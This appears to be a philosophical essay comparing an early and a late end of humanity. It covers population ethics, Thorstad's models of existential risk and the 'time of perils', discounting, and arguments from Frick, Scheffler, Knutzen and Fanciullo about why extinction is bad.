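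Counting animals can also reverse what the average view implies. Suppose that 10,000 billion animals have lived besides the humans in the example, each with a welfare of −1. The average over all creatures is about −0.5 if humanity ends early and about −0.1 if it ends late. The second group of humans therefore raises the average, although it lowered the average when we counted only people. In principle we would have to include creatures on other planets too, so the value of a human future would depend on their welfare.

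### The procreation asymmetry

Many people accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a reason not to create a miserable child but no reason to create a happy one just for the child's sake. Applied to the value of outcomes, the view is that adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse.

The asymmetry seems to favour an early end. If people go on having children, some of those children will have terrible lives. Those lives count against continuing, and the happy lives don't count in favour of it, so, as the philosopher Nils Holtug has argued, it would be better to stop having children.

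Mogensen thinks this argument fails, because it assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to something bad. He uses an argument of John Broome's to show that believers in the asymmetry have to reject that assumption. Consider three outcomes:

| | Afryea's welfare | Beom-seok's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

The asymmetry implies that B is not worse than A, since B only adds a life worth living. C is better than B, because the same two people exist and C has more welfare and perfect equality. So C is not worse than A. Yet C differs from A only in a loss to Afryea, which is bad, and the addition of Beom-seok, which is supposed to be neutral. The neutral addition has cancelled the loss. Broome calls such neutrality "greedy". If adding good lives can cancel a loss to Afryea, it can presumably also cancel the badness of some miserable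 lives, and Holtug's conclusion no longer follows.

Greedy neutrality can also cancel out gains. Suppose that Afryea would have a welfare level of 6 instead of 5 if Beom-seok existed at level 1. Similar reasoning shows that this is not better than Afryea living alone at 5, even though she gains and Beom-seok's life is worth living. Handfield's case has the same structure. His third generation gains from having successors, and he argues that this makes the longer history better. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can agree that the third generation gains but deny that the longer history is better overall. So the asymmetry supports an early end less than people often suppose, but it also makes a later end very hard to recommend.

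### Benatar's argument

Benatar's case against having children applies a similar asymmetry within a single life. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. Compared with never existing, the pains in a life count against it and the pleasures give it no advantage. On this view, coming into existence is always a harm because every life contains some pain. Each additional generation adds to the harm, so it would be better if there were no more people, and an earlier end is better than a later one.

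Critics usually attack Benatar's claim about absent pleasures. Mogensen grants it for the sake of argument and objects to the final step, comparing two versions of a life with two periods. In one version, both periods contain mild pleasure, with a welfare of 1 in each. In the other, the first period is blissful, at 5, and the second contains mild suffering, at −1. Benatar accepts that the first version would be no worse than never existing, because it contains no pain. The second version seems better for the person than the first. If it is, it can't be worse than never existing either, even though it contains pain.

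To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to say that accepting some pain at one time for greater happiness at another is never better for a person. It would follow that much dentistry and most mountaineering are not worth the pain. He could perhaps reply that such trade-offs make sense only for people who already exist, but it is not clear why this would help him, since the two versions compare lives that a single person might lead.

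### Sagan's 500 trillion

If additional good lives do make the world better, the next question is how many there could be. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave a famous estimate when he was writing about nuclear war. He supposed that humanity might last for 10 million years, with a constant population of 5 billion and an average lifespan of 100 years:

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{100} \times 5\text{ billion} = 500\text{ trillion people}$$

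A population of 5 billion replaces itself 100,000 times in that period, which gives 500 trillion people. If each had a welfare of 40, their lives would add 20,000 trillion units on the total view. With a critical level of 45, the same lives would make the outcome worse by 2,500 trillion units. Adding more people makes the gain or loss larger on either theory, but it doesn't make either theory more plausible.

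Bostrom's estimate is larger still. He assumed a population of only one billion lasting for a billion years, which gives $10^{16}$ lives. He inferred that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. All these population figures are for how many people could live if nothing went wrong. The number we should expect depends on how likely humanity is to survive each century.

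### Delay and lasting safety

Suppose the risk of extinction is the same every year. Call it $r$, and let $L$ be the number of further years that humanity can expect to survive. Humanity gets through this year with probability $1-r$, and if it does, it has gained one year and faces the same prospects as before:

$$L = (1-r)(1+L), \quad\text{so}\quad L = \frac{1-r}{r}$$

Now suppose somebody removes this year's risk entirely but leaves every later year as dangerous as before. Humanity is certain to survive this year, so its expected future becomes $1+L$. The intervention adds exactly one year, whatever the value of $r$. The expected future rises from 999 years to 1,000 if the yearly risk is 0.001, and from four years to five if it is 0.2.

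Removing a risk adds far more expected years if the danger is temporary. Suppose that humanity faces a single risk of 0.001 and, if it survives, enters a safe period with an expected length of a million years. Removing that risk adds $0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000$ expected years. This is a thousand times as much as in the first case, although the risk is the same size, because survival leads to safety rather than to another dangerous year.

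The philosopher David Thorstad uses this difference to challenge the astronomical estimates. His 2023 paper, *High risk, low reward*, uses a model that he credits to Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, with centuries in place of years. Thorstad accepts his opponents' broadly consequentialist framework, in which future lives count. Even so, if risk is constant, eliminating it for a century is worth exactly one century of human life, which is a great deal but far short of 500 trillion people.

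In this model, a high existential risk weakens the case for working to reduce it, although people who do that work often support their case by arguing that the risk is high. At 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries, so there is little future to protect. Even an intervention that cut the risk by a tenth in every century forever would add only five-ninths of a century. Letting the value of each century grow strengthens the case, but much more if the risk is low.

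Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same correction to several published estimates of the number of future people. Applied to Sagan's assumptions, it gives these figures:

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future people |
|---|---|
| None for 10 million years | 500 trillion |
| One in a million | About 476 trillion |
| 0.1% | About 5 trillion |
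| 1% | About 495 billion |
| 20% | 20 billion |

The paper also shows how a reduction in risk can sound smaller than it is. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a change in the probability of surviving for the whole billion years. If the risk were constant, it would have to be below two in a million per century for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting so long. The risk would have to stay that low far into the future, and people today can do little about the risks of, say, the year 900,000.

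A third correction concerns births. Sagan kept the population constant, and many larger estimates assume that people will fill whatever space they can settle. But birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. Thorstad cites projections by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that no more than 20 to 30 billion people will be born in the future if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. He concedes that such projections may be wrong, and over two thousand years they almost certainly will be. This is the weakest of his corrections, but it still weakens the case for treating a constant population as a cautious assumption.

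On the total view, extinction in 1,000,000 years is still about a thousand times as good as extinction in 1,000 years if population and welfare stay the same. Thorstad's arguments do not affect this original comparison, because it takes the dates as fixed. He disputes how much of the difference in value anyone can bring about by reducing a risk today.

### Could the danger end?

Sagan thought humanity might be passing through a dangerous period because technology had made it powerful before it became wise, and that a civilisation that survived this period might be fairly safe afterwards. *High risk, low reward* models this "time of perils". Suppose the risk is 20% per century while the danger lasts, then falls to 0.01%, and we can cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the danger lasts two centuries, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life. If it lasts 20 centuries, the cut is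 worth three centuries, and if it lasts 50, a tenth of a century, about the same as if the danger never ended.

Thorstad compares this to the position of someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but will probably live a long and happy life if she survives it. She should spend a lot on her safety. If she faces the same daily risk for a whole year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

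Thorstad doubts that the danger will be short-lived. More international unity might make governments take extinction more seriously, but some countries contain more than 5% of the world's people, so he estimates that uniting everyone would multiply those countries' concern by at most twenty. Greater wealth might lead societies to spend more on safety, but new safety technologies can themselves be dangerous, as a machine that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also deflect them towards it. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI might end the danger, which several of his critics rely on.

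One of them, commenting on his forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, thinks extinction risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. He expects cheap detection of pathogens, settlements in space and AI systems that enforce treaties for billions of years. Even a 50% chance of reaching such a state would give humanity an expected future of nearly the same order of magnitude in length as certainty would.

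Another commenter objects to the assumption of constant risk. If humanity is still here after 79 centuries, that is evidence that the risk was lower than we feared. Suppose we think the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. The average risk is about 10%, and a constant risk of 10% would give us nine more centuries on average. But we should expect about 500, the average of four centuries at 20% risk and 999 at 0.1%.

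This is a good objection to Thorstad's pessimism about how long humanity will last, but it is less effective against his claim about the value of reducing risk. Removing one century's risk adds one century whether the true risk is 20% or 0.1%, so it also adds one century when we are unsure which is right. It adds more only if there is some chance that the risk is high now and will fall later. A third comment in the same discussion warns against counting both the large risk reductions possible in permanently dangerous worlds and the long futures found only in safe ones.

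*Extinction risk and longtermism* tries to fill this gap by distinguishing state risks from transition risks. We face a state risk, such as an asteroid strike, for as long as we remain in a certain condition, but a transition risk only while something changes. The development of superintelligent AI might be a transition risk, because if it did not kill us when it arrived, the danger might be largely over. The essay puts the probability of some development that secures humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, which it acknowledges is a subjective judgement. In the earlier example, a 5% chance that survival leads to a million safe years would by itself make removing a 0.001 risk worth 50 expected years.

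The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1% chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true would make the expected stakes very high. Thorstad calls this move the nontrivial probability gambit in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He says we could also imagine a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, and nobody would give that a 1% chance. The hypothesis requires that the risk is high now, falls within a few centuries by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and then stays low for a million years or more. Thorstad does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of even one in a hundred thousand.

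Yetter-Chappell answers that he was making a point about how expected value works, and that endless carols are far less credible than a safer future. He is right about the logic, because showing that a hypothesis is poorly supported, or even probably false, does not show that we can ignore it when the stakes are this large. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes the same point, noting that the probability of a huge future would have to shrink in proportion to its size for the two to cancel out.

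But Thorstad is right that somebody has to defend the number. If safety would last a million years, the chance of achieving it must be about one in a thousand to add as much as one year's delay. If it would last a billion years, a chance of one in a million would be enough. Thorstad's strongest point is that the hypothesis requires all its parts to be true together. The comparison with carols is his weakest, since the critics have at least described ways the danger could end. Given how little anyone knows about technology a few centuries from now, a probability well above one in a thousand seems reasonable for a million years of safety. Nothing in this exchange establishes 50%, though.

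### Compared with what?

How much we lose through extinction also depends on what we imagine happening instead. Mogensen imagines history without the cause of extinction but otherwise unchanged, then asks how well things would go if humanity survived to a chosen date. After that date, we stop assuming survival and use our best estimate of the remaining risks.

Preventing one cause of extinction does not remove the others. Suppose a pandemic kills everyone this century, and that without it humanity would have faced a 20% risk of extinction per century from other sources. Humanity then loses four expected centuries beyond the present one. If the other risks were one in a million per century, it would lose about a million expected centuries, though the number of deaths in the pandemic would be the same. The size of the loss therefore depends on whether avoiding the pandemic would have brought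 lasting safety or only delayed extinction.

Mogensen adds that some causes are hard to imagine away. We can picture the present world without a particular engineered virus, but not without climate change, because existing and planned fossil-fuel plants already commit us to more than 1.5°C of warming, and removing all of that would mean rewriting a century of history. It is unclear which milder scenario would be the right comparison. His method also leaves out futures in which the threat leaves a ruined civilisation behind, because we imagine the threat completely absent. Those futures might be far more likely than a close escape followed by prosperity.

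### Giving later lives less weight

Economists often discount the future because humanity might go extinct. The *Stern Review* on climate change discounted for an extinction risk of 0.1% per year, which implies that humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. A pure time preference, by contrast, means giving welfare less weight the later it occurs, even if it is certain to occur. S. J. Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek defended such a preference in 2024.

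A pure time preference of 0.1% per year has the same mathematical effect as Stern's extinction risk. If every year is equally good, the next 1,000 years are worth about 632 present years and the next million are worth about 999. The later end is still better, but only about 1.6 times as good, compared with 1,000 times without discounting. Nearly all of Sagan's 500 trillion people likewise get almost no weight.

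But their suffering has almost no weight either. If we apply the preference consistently to the past, a headache in ancient Rome was also about seven times as bad as the same headache today. We might avoid this by saying that our concern should fade with distance from us in either direction. That may be a sensible account of what we owe to strangers in the far future, but it resembles the generation-centred reasons that Lenman already accepts. From an impersonal standpoint, it is hard to see why it should matter when someone suffers. Thorstad notes that if his calculations are right, this kind of discounting is less necessary, because the risk of extinction already makes the expected future much smaller.

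### Paying for an earlier end

Even on the total view, a later end need not be better if the present generation must give up enough wellbeing to reach it. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, imagines an intergalactic salesman who offers everyone alive a pill that would raise them to the highest possible level of flourishing but make them infertile. Everyone agrees to take it, and humanity ends peacefully when they die. Da Silva argues that this could be better than carrying on for thousands or millions of years, provided the pill is good enough.

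On the total view this has to be correct, since a large enough gain can outweigh any finite loss. Suppose the pill prevents Sagan's 500 trillion future people from existing, and 8 billion people take it. To make up for the loss, each of them would need to gain as much welfare as 62,500 whole lives contain. Da Silva concedes that, given human biology, the possible gain is probably too small to make up for losing millions of years, so he has to imagine a pill that takes us beyond human limits. On the average view the gain can be much smaller, because the pill only has to raise average welfare by more than the missing generations would have.

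He also describes a weaker pill, which would give everyone a life as good as the best anyone has now. If a later generation could have the full-strength version, we should refuse the weak one, because from an impartial perspective the present generation has no special claim to the benefit. The same reasoning would count against giving up the future for any gain that later people could enjoy more.

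Da Silva finds further support in the thought that the last person's death is no worse than the second-to-last person's, even though it completes humanity's extinction. Most people will probably agree, but by then humanity has no future left to lose, since one survivor can't have children. The total view also implies that the last death is no worse, but it would imply something very different about the deaths of the last couple who could have children.

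## Reasons for a later end that do not rest on adding lives

Some philosophers think that human extinction would be a great loss but deny that we have any reason to create people just because their lives would be good. Knutzen counts Jonathan Bennett and Johann Frick among them. They can't explain this loss with the total view, on which a later end is better because it adds good lives, so they have to point to something else that extinction would destroy.

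Reasons for a later end that do not rest on adding lives have different implications for whether humanity should end in 1,000 years or 1,000,000. If humanity produces something of value for as long as it lasts, a later end is better. If it could finish producing that value in, say, 50,000 years, an end before then is worse than an end after, but an end at 60,000 years is as good as one at 1,000,000. If people don't want humanity to end during their own lifetimes, people in every century have that reason, so it favours neither date.

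### Humanity as valuable in itself

Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) starts from the idea that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) reports that Frick puts humanity in the same category as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Frick adds that people who respond properly to such a thing will be disposed to make sure it survives. If both claims are true, we have a reason to prevent extinction whether or not adding happy people makes the world better. This is also a reason to create new people, but only because humanity can't survive without them.

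This reason doesn't depend on how many people there are. Handfield saw no reason to prefer his long history of a small town to his short history of a large city. Frick's view seems to give one, because something of final value survives longer in the small town. Not everyone will see this as an advantage of Frick's view, since nobody in the longer history is any better off.

Frick thinks we have a reason to ensure that humanity flourishes, not that it "grimly soldiers on", and that this reason would presumably give way if our descendants' lives were not worth living. So on his view a later end is better, as long as people are doing well.

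It is harder to say how much better a later end would be. A painting that lasts 2,000 years is not obviously twice as valuable as one that lasts 1,000, and a curator who cares about it will try to save it at either age. Likewise, someone with the disposition Frick describes would resist extinction in 1,000,000 years as firmly as in 1,000. That gives people in every century a reason to keep humanity going, but it doesn't show how to compare the two complete histories. Frick can still reply to Lenman that the reason comes from what humanity is, not from anyone's place in the sequence of generations, so a visitor from another planet could have it too.

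Much also depends on which feature of humanity is valuable. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that leaves people alive but unable to reason. If humanity's value lies in its reason and culture, saving the species after such a virus would not preserve that value.

### Scheffler's doomsday and infertility cases

Samuel Scheffler considers how the prospect of extinction would affect people already alive. In *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks us to imagine learning that we will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. He expects that many of the things we do would come to seem pointless, even though the disaster would not shorten our lives. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humans have become infertile and no one has been born for more than twenty-five years. He expects people to lose heart in this case too,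 although the infertility doesn't kill anyone.

Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean other people's lives after our own deaths. He contrasts our horror at these two cases with our calm about the fact that everyone now alive will die. He concludes that, in one sense, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love, because without those strangers we would find it much harder to care about anything else.

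A reviewer of the book in Boston Review suggests instead that the contrast arises because we love people knowing that they will die, so we have already partly adjusted to their deaths, but we don't think of our species as having a normal lifespan. The reviewer also points out that a necessary condition for everything we value need not be what we value most. The Big Bang is such a condition, yet we care more about our families.

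According to the reviewer, a fair test would make us choose between future strangers and the people we love. Suppose you belong to a tribe that makes up half of humanity and includes everyone you know, but has become infertile. If the tribe dies now, the remaining people will restore the population within four generations, and humanity will last about three more after that. You can either save your tribe or give humanity those extra generations. The reviewer doesn't know what people would choose and suspects they would predict their own choices badly, partly because they want to look good. This seems a fair criticism of Scheffler's ranking. But the argument about timing depends only on the claim that the doomsday case would move us, and the criticism doesn't show that claim to be false.

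The demoralisation seems to depend on the end being near. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away, and would be much less funny if it were six months away. Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who wrote commentaries on Scheffler's lectures, think his cases show that each of us has a self-regarding reason to hope humanity survives us. The reviewer adds that this reason might extend only a few generations past our deaths, in which case even a horrible climate disaster would be acceptable from this point of view if it came late enough. So the two cases give us reason to hope that humanity does not end in our lifetimes, or for a century or two afterwards. People alive shortly before an end in the year 1,000,000 would be as demoralised as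 people alive shortly before an end in the year 1,000.

### Does anything matter if there is a last generation?

Scheffler also makes the stronger claim that we are justified in caring about things only if humanity really will continue. To connect this to the claim that things matter to us only if we believe humanity will continue, he imagines that we have lost heart because humanity has no future, and that an all-powerful being offers us two remedies. It could restore that future or give us a drug that makes us falsely believe in one. Most of us would think the drug much worse, because our activities would then only seem to matter.

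The reviewer doubts that the stronger claim is complete as it stands. A human future made up entirely of Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, or of people watching reality shows, would hardly give what we do now a point. So we seem to need successors whose own lives contain things worth valuing. The reviewer compares this dependence to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's return has to come from those who join later.

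The comparison raises a serious difficulty if what a generation does matters only when it has successors whose activities also matter. The last generation has no successors, so nothing it does matters. The generation before it then has no successors whose activities matter, so nothing it does matters either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, back to the first humans. Since there will be a last generation, this would mean that nothing has ever mattered, and delaying the end by a million years would not help.

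Scheffler can avoid this result by holding that only part of the value of people's lives depends on having successors, much as Handfield distinguishes private from shared goods. The childless people in James's novel would still have reason to relieve one another's pain, and that relief would be worth having even with nobody to follow them. On this view the last generation's lives keep some of their value, but a later end brings only the modest benefit that Handfield's model already describes.

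### Valuing things and wanting them to last

Scheffler also argues that valuing something normally involves caring whether it persists. Much of what people value, such as languages, sciences and traditions, persists only if people keep it going. Valuing these things therefore involves wanting humanity to continue. The argument includes no date after which humanity may stop, so it also applies to the distant future.

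Still, this reason may weaken with time. Knutzen observes that Scheffler's argument emphasises continuation and gives no value to cultural progress as such. On that argument alone, each generation might as well hope for a culture that never changes. But cultures change a great deal, and by the year 900,000 someone alive today might recognise almost nothing in them. A person who wants her language and traditions to survive has little reason to care whether humanity ends before or after everyone has forgotten them.

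Scheffler's later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), also appeals to reasons that don't depend on anyone's attachments. Fanciullo explains that these reasons come from the value of humanity itself and favour extending the chain of generations indefinitely, so long as people can flourish. This brings Scheffler's view close to Frick's, with the same advantages and uncertainty about how much each extra century is worth.

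In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* (2004), Trisel argues that our efforts can be worthwhile even if humanity doesn't last. People who find everything pointless because humanity will end have often adopted lasting a long time as a standard of significance without noticing it, and they can drop that standard. A nurse who eases a patient's pain has done something worthwhile, whatever the state of the galaxy in a billion years.

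Trisel seems right that an effort can be worthwhile without leaving a permanent result. Scheffler could accept this, because his cases concern humanity ending soon, not just ending someday. But his argument also needs valuing something to involve wanting it to last, and it doesn't always. Someone can love a concert and be glad that it finishes after two hours. Valuing a friendship or an old forest does seem to involve wanting it to last, and it would be hard to understand someone who valued one but didn't care if it vanished tomorrow. The argument therefore depends on whether humanity is more like the forest or the concert, and valuing humanity doesn't by itself settle that.

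The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the forest-lover's attitude in *Rescuing Conservatism*. He thought it reasonable to favour a valuable thing that already exists over a somewhat better replacement. Someone with this attitude would refuse to swap an old college for a new one with slightly better scholars, though a big enough improvement might change her mind. This attitude, called conservative valuing, also provides an objection to replacing humanity. Cohen distinguished valuing a thing as the particular thing it is from valuing it because of a personal connection to it. A stranger could value humanity in the first way, so a conservative reason to keep humanity going need not be generation-centred.

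Cohen was not writing about extinction, but the conservative attitude he describes gives people in each century a reason to put off the end of humanity. It doesn't follow that a longer history is better. The attitude favours existing things over merely possible ones, so at any date when humanity exists, people who value it conservatively will want to keep it. But someone who compares a complete history of 1,000 years with one of 1,000,000 years is not at any date within either, and for her both are just possibilities.

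### Unfinished business

Bennett felt that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, but he called this a personal preference. Knutzen tries to turn it into a reason that other people should accept. His argument rests on the premises that humanity has taken on projects with goals it can reach or at least approach, that reaching some of these goals would be valuable and not only because it would make people better off, and that nobody will reach them if humanity dies out first. He concludes that extinction before these goals are reached is bad in a way that later extinction is not.

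The argument from unfinished business rests on what Knutzen calls progress-value, the value of completing a project or getting closer to its goal. His main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. We can make progress towards that aim even if we never fully achieve it. He assumes, for the sake of the contrast, that art has no such aim. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. It may still be valuable to keep making art, and Knutzen calls the value of carrying on in this way perpetuation-value.

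Knutzen leaves out projects that many people would put first, such as making institutions fair and making sure everyone has enough to eat. These may be more urgent than launching another space probe, but he thinks they are things we must do if humanity continues, not reasons for it to continue. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be such a reason.

Scientific progress usually makes people better off, so Knutzen tries to separate its value from welfare by comparing two futures with the same average welfare. In one, humanity lasts a long time at a low level of cultural achievement. In the other, it lasts a shorter time but reaches its full cultural potential. The longer future would contain more total welfare, but he thinks the shorter one would be more meaningful and that we could rationally choose it. If he is right, this value can favour an earlier end, which makes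 it a real alternative to counting lives.

Knutzen considers the worry that achievements of this kind are like a chain of lights that people form across a landscape to make a beautiful pattern visible only from space, where nobody will ever see it. Forming the chain would be pointless if nobody got anything out of it. He replies that science differs because people pursue it for the sake of something worth having, and because taking part can give their lives meaning. This reply helps, but its second reason is a benefit to the participants, which is close to the welfare he meant to set aside. The argument therefore depends on the first reason, which will convince only those who already think that understanding nature has value apart from anyone's welfare.

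For those who do, Knutzen can also answer Lenman's likely reply that we want science finished only because we are involved in it. He thinks it would be strangely narcissistic to care mainly about our own small contribution, and he compares science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. The early runners share in the victory though they don't live to see it, and a person who never runs can still hope that the race will be finished. It doesn't matter which people finish it, so the value of finishing is impersonal.

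The argument counts against extinction only before a certain point. Knutzen accepts that, on this account, there would be "no disvalue in extinction" if science were complete in 50,000 years and no other worthwhile project remained. The same would be true if humanity had never taken on projects with goals. He recognises that many people will find this implausible, and answers that unfinished business is only one of several reasons why extinction can be bad.

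Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, argues that Knutzen doesn't need to accept these results. Knutzen draws on Susan Wolf's account of meaning in individual lives, on which a life has meaning when a person actively engages in worthwhile projects that she cares about. Masny asks what would follow if the meaning of humanity's history worked in the same way, and finds three differences from Knutzen's view:

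- **Not all the reasons run out.** Wolf's examples of meaningful lives include Cézanne and Mother Teresa as well as Einstein. Builders can finish the Sagrada Família, the church in Barcelona that they began over 140 years ago, but nobody can finish making art. Nor will there be a day when the work of making sure people treat each other decently is over.
- **Humanity needn't have begun.** A person with an aimless life has a reason to find something worthwhile to do. If humanity had never pursued knowledge, art or moral improvement, it would likewise have a reason to start, and therefore a reason to survive long enough to do so.
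- **Time has no special importance.** Suppose humanity completes science in fifty years in one future and in five thousand years in another, with the same total effort by equally many people. Masny thinks the two futures are about equally meaningful. We should normally prefer a longer future only because science takes time.

If Masny is right, considerations of meaning support something close to "the later the better". His third point also makes the view more like theories that count lives, because a short, crowded history could contain as much meaning as a long, sparse one. As he says, extinction would again be bad because of its opportunity cost, in this case lost meaning.

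All of this depends on the analogy with individual lives, which Masny assumes but does not defend. Someone could reject the analogy to keep Knutzen's end point, but would then need another account of what makes a history meaningful. In a footnote, Masny mentions Wolf's view that we should want enough meaning in a life, and perhaps not as much as possible, but he leaves open whether the same is true of history. If it is, and human history could become meaningful enough within 10,000 years, then meaning would give us no reason to want the other 990,000, even if artists were still painting at the end.

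### Rational activity

If humanity matters because it contains creatures who think and act for reasons, a later end would be better, since they would do so for longer. Owen Clifton examines this idea in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* (2025). He wanted an alternative to the utilitarian case for postponing extinction. The utilitarian case has trouble explaining why it matters so much whether the future is utopian or dystopian, because a large dystopia could contain more net happiness than a small utopia.

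According to the abstract published by Queen's University, Clifton regretfully concludes that the alternative is worse off than the view it was meant to replace. The usual complaint against utilitarianism is that we have no reason to create happy people. Similarly, we have reason to help existing people become rational, but no reason to create rational people. A child who can't reason well because nobody has taught her can be helped, but there is nobody to help if she never exists.

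The dystopia objection also seems to apply here. A successful tyranny needs capable planners, engineers and informers, who would do plenty of reasoning. We could require that the reasoning serve good ends or that people live well, but then most of the value would come from those conditions rather than from the reasoning. If rational activity did have the value its defenders suppose, a later end would be better, but Clifton gives good reasons to doubt that it does.

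### What we owe the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that letting humanity die out would wrong the many people who made grave sacrifices for later generations and for humanity's long-term future, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if the later generations exist and have lives worth living. This reason fits well with the pure time preference they later defended, since a person who gives little weight to lives in the distant future can still have obligations to the dead.

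How long humanity has to last to meet these obligations depends on what the sacrifices were for. Suppose a woman died in 1944 so that her grandchildren could grow up in freedom, and they did. Her sacrifice has already been worthwhile, and extinction in 1,000 years would not change that. Someone who gave up his career to bury nuclear waste so that it would stay safe for 100,000 years has a stronger claim against us. So the argument mostly supports the view that humanity should not end before a certain point, but that point keeps moving because each generation makes its own sacrifices. Whenever humanity ends, some of the most recent sacrifices will have been for nothing, unless the last generations stop making them for a future they know won't come.

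It is also unclear whether the dead have a claim of this kind. Knutzen accepts that past injustices give us reason to remember them and make amends, but doubts that they give us any reason to perpetuate the species. Past sacrifices for the future may give us such a reason, because some of the people who made them wanted the species to continue. Even then, there are limits to what their wishes can require of us. If a grandfather worked all his life so that the family farm would survive, his granddaughter has some reason to keep it, but hardly a duty to have children she doesn't want so that someone can inherit it.

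### Complaints that only the living can make

Neither the dead nor the unborn have a decisive say on the contractualist view in Finneron-Burns's 2017 paper. T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism lets people object to a principle only on their own behalf, by pointing to what it would do to someone in their position.

People who would never exist can't object to extinction, because there are no such people. The loss of civilisation doesn't provide an objection either, because it is not by itself a burden on any particular person. The remaining grounds for objecting are the pain, early deaths and despair of people already alive.

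Scheffler's infertility case strengthens the objection from despair. If he is right that people would lose interest in much of what they value, even an extinction that killed nobody could do serious harm. But this harm falls on whoever is alive at the time. People alive at an end in 1,000,000 years would be owed the same respect as people alive at an end in 1,000 years, and contractualism gives no reason to prefer one date to the other in itself. If everyone freely chose to have no children, and nobody suffered from the choice, nobody would have a complaint.

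An outcome can be terrible without anyone having acted wrongly, as Parfit's case of the thousand-year lives was meant to show. So that last result does not quite refute the view, though some people will think it does. But contractualists do have to accept that no one has a complaint about the loss of all art and science unless some existing person minds.

### Fanciullo's challenge

Fanciullo argues that if we already think good lives make the world better, we don't need a further value such as Frick's, and that adding one creates problems. He argues against Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard, who all hold that humanity's survival matters partly because future lives would be good and partly for some other reason. He prefers the view that only the welfare of future lives counts.

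He first imagines an endless future in which every life is miserable. Extinction would be better, so humanity's additional value can't be great enough to outweigh that much misery. He then imagines a future in which every life falls just short of being worth living, and supposes that defenders of additional value would still prefer extinction. They would prefer survival if every life were just barely worth living. The first of these two futures can be changed into the second by replacing lives just short of worth living with lives barely worth living, one at a time. At some point in this series, survival must become better than extinction.

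An invented example with only 1,000 future people shows the problem. Each life has a welfare of 1 or −1, and $g$ is the number of good ones. If $V$ is the additional value of humanity's survival, the outcome compared with extinction is worth

$$g - (1{,}000 - g) + V = 2g - 1{,}000 + V$$

| Good lives | Bad lives | Total welfare | Value if $V = 0$ | Value if $V = 1$ | Value if $V = 400$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
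| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,400 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 400 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 398 |
| 300 | 700 | −400 | −400 | −399 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −999 | −600 |

Survival is better than extinction when its total value, including the additional value $V$, is above zero. If $V$ is 1, it makes a difference only when good and bad lives exactly balance, and Fanciullo wonders why anyone would bother to posit it. If $V$ is 400, it makes survival better than extinction in many futures where bad lives outnumber good ones, but Fanciullo sees no principled way to explain why $V$ is 400 and not 300 or 500.

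Defenders could reply that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. In Parfit's example, it seems wrong to call either Einstein or Bach the greater genius, but also wrong to call them exactly equal, because one more paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater. Human survival and a small amount of net suffering may be just as hard to compare. Fanciullo thinks a similar problem remains. If survival is clearly worse than extinction when all the lives are bad, there must still be a first future in the series that is clearly worse, and he sees no principled way of finding it.

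The additional value might also be conditional, so that humanity has it only if total welfare is not negative. Fanciullo objects that it would then amount to no more than the difference between one life just worth living and one just not worth living. But in the example, a conditional value of 400 would make the balanced future worth 400, which could justify large sacrifices by people now alive to bring it about. A stronger objection is that if one good life out of 1,000 became slightly bad, the value of the whole future would fall from 400 to −2, and it is hard to believe that so much could depend on one barely noticeable change.

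Fanciullo returned to this version in *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), which *Philosophical Studies* included in its January 2026 issue. He finds that conditional views have advantages over "outright" ones, but ends by sketching a challenge they still have to meet.

Fanciullo concedes in the earlier paper that he has not shown additional value views to be false. Humanity's value might have an exact weight even if we can't discover it. His complaint about arbitrary weights also applies more widely than he suggests. Anyone who adds up welfare must decide how many pleasant afternoons make up for a month of severe depression, and has no principled way to choose that number either. His view has fewer weights to choose, but it gives clear answers partly because it takes the welfare numbers as given.

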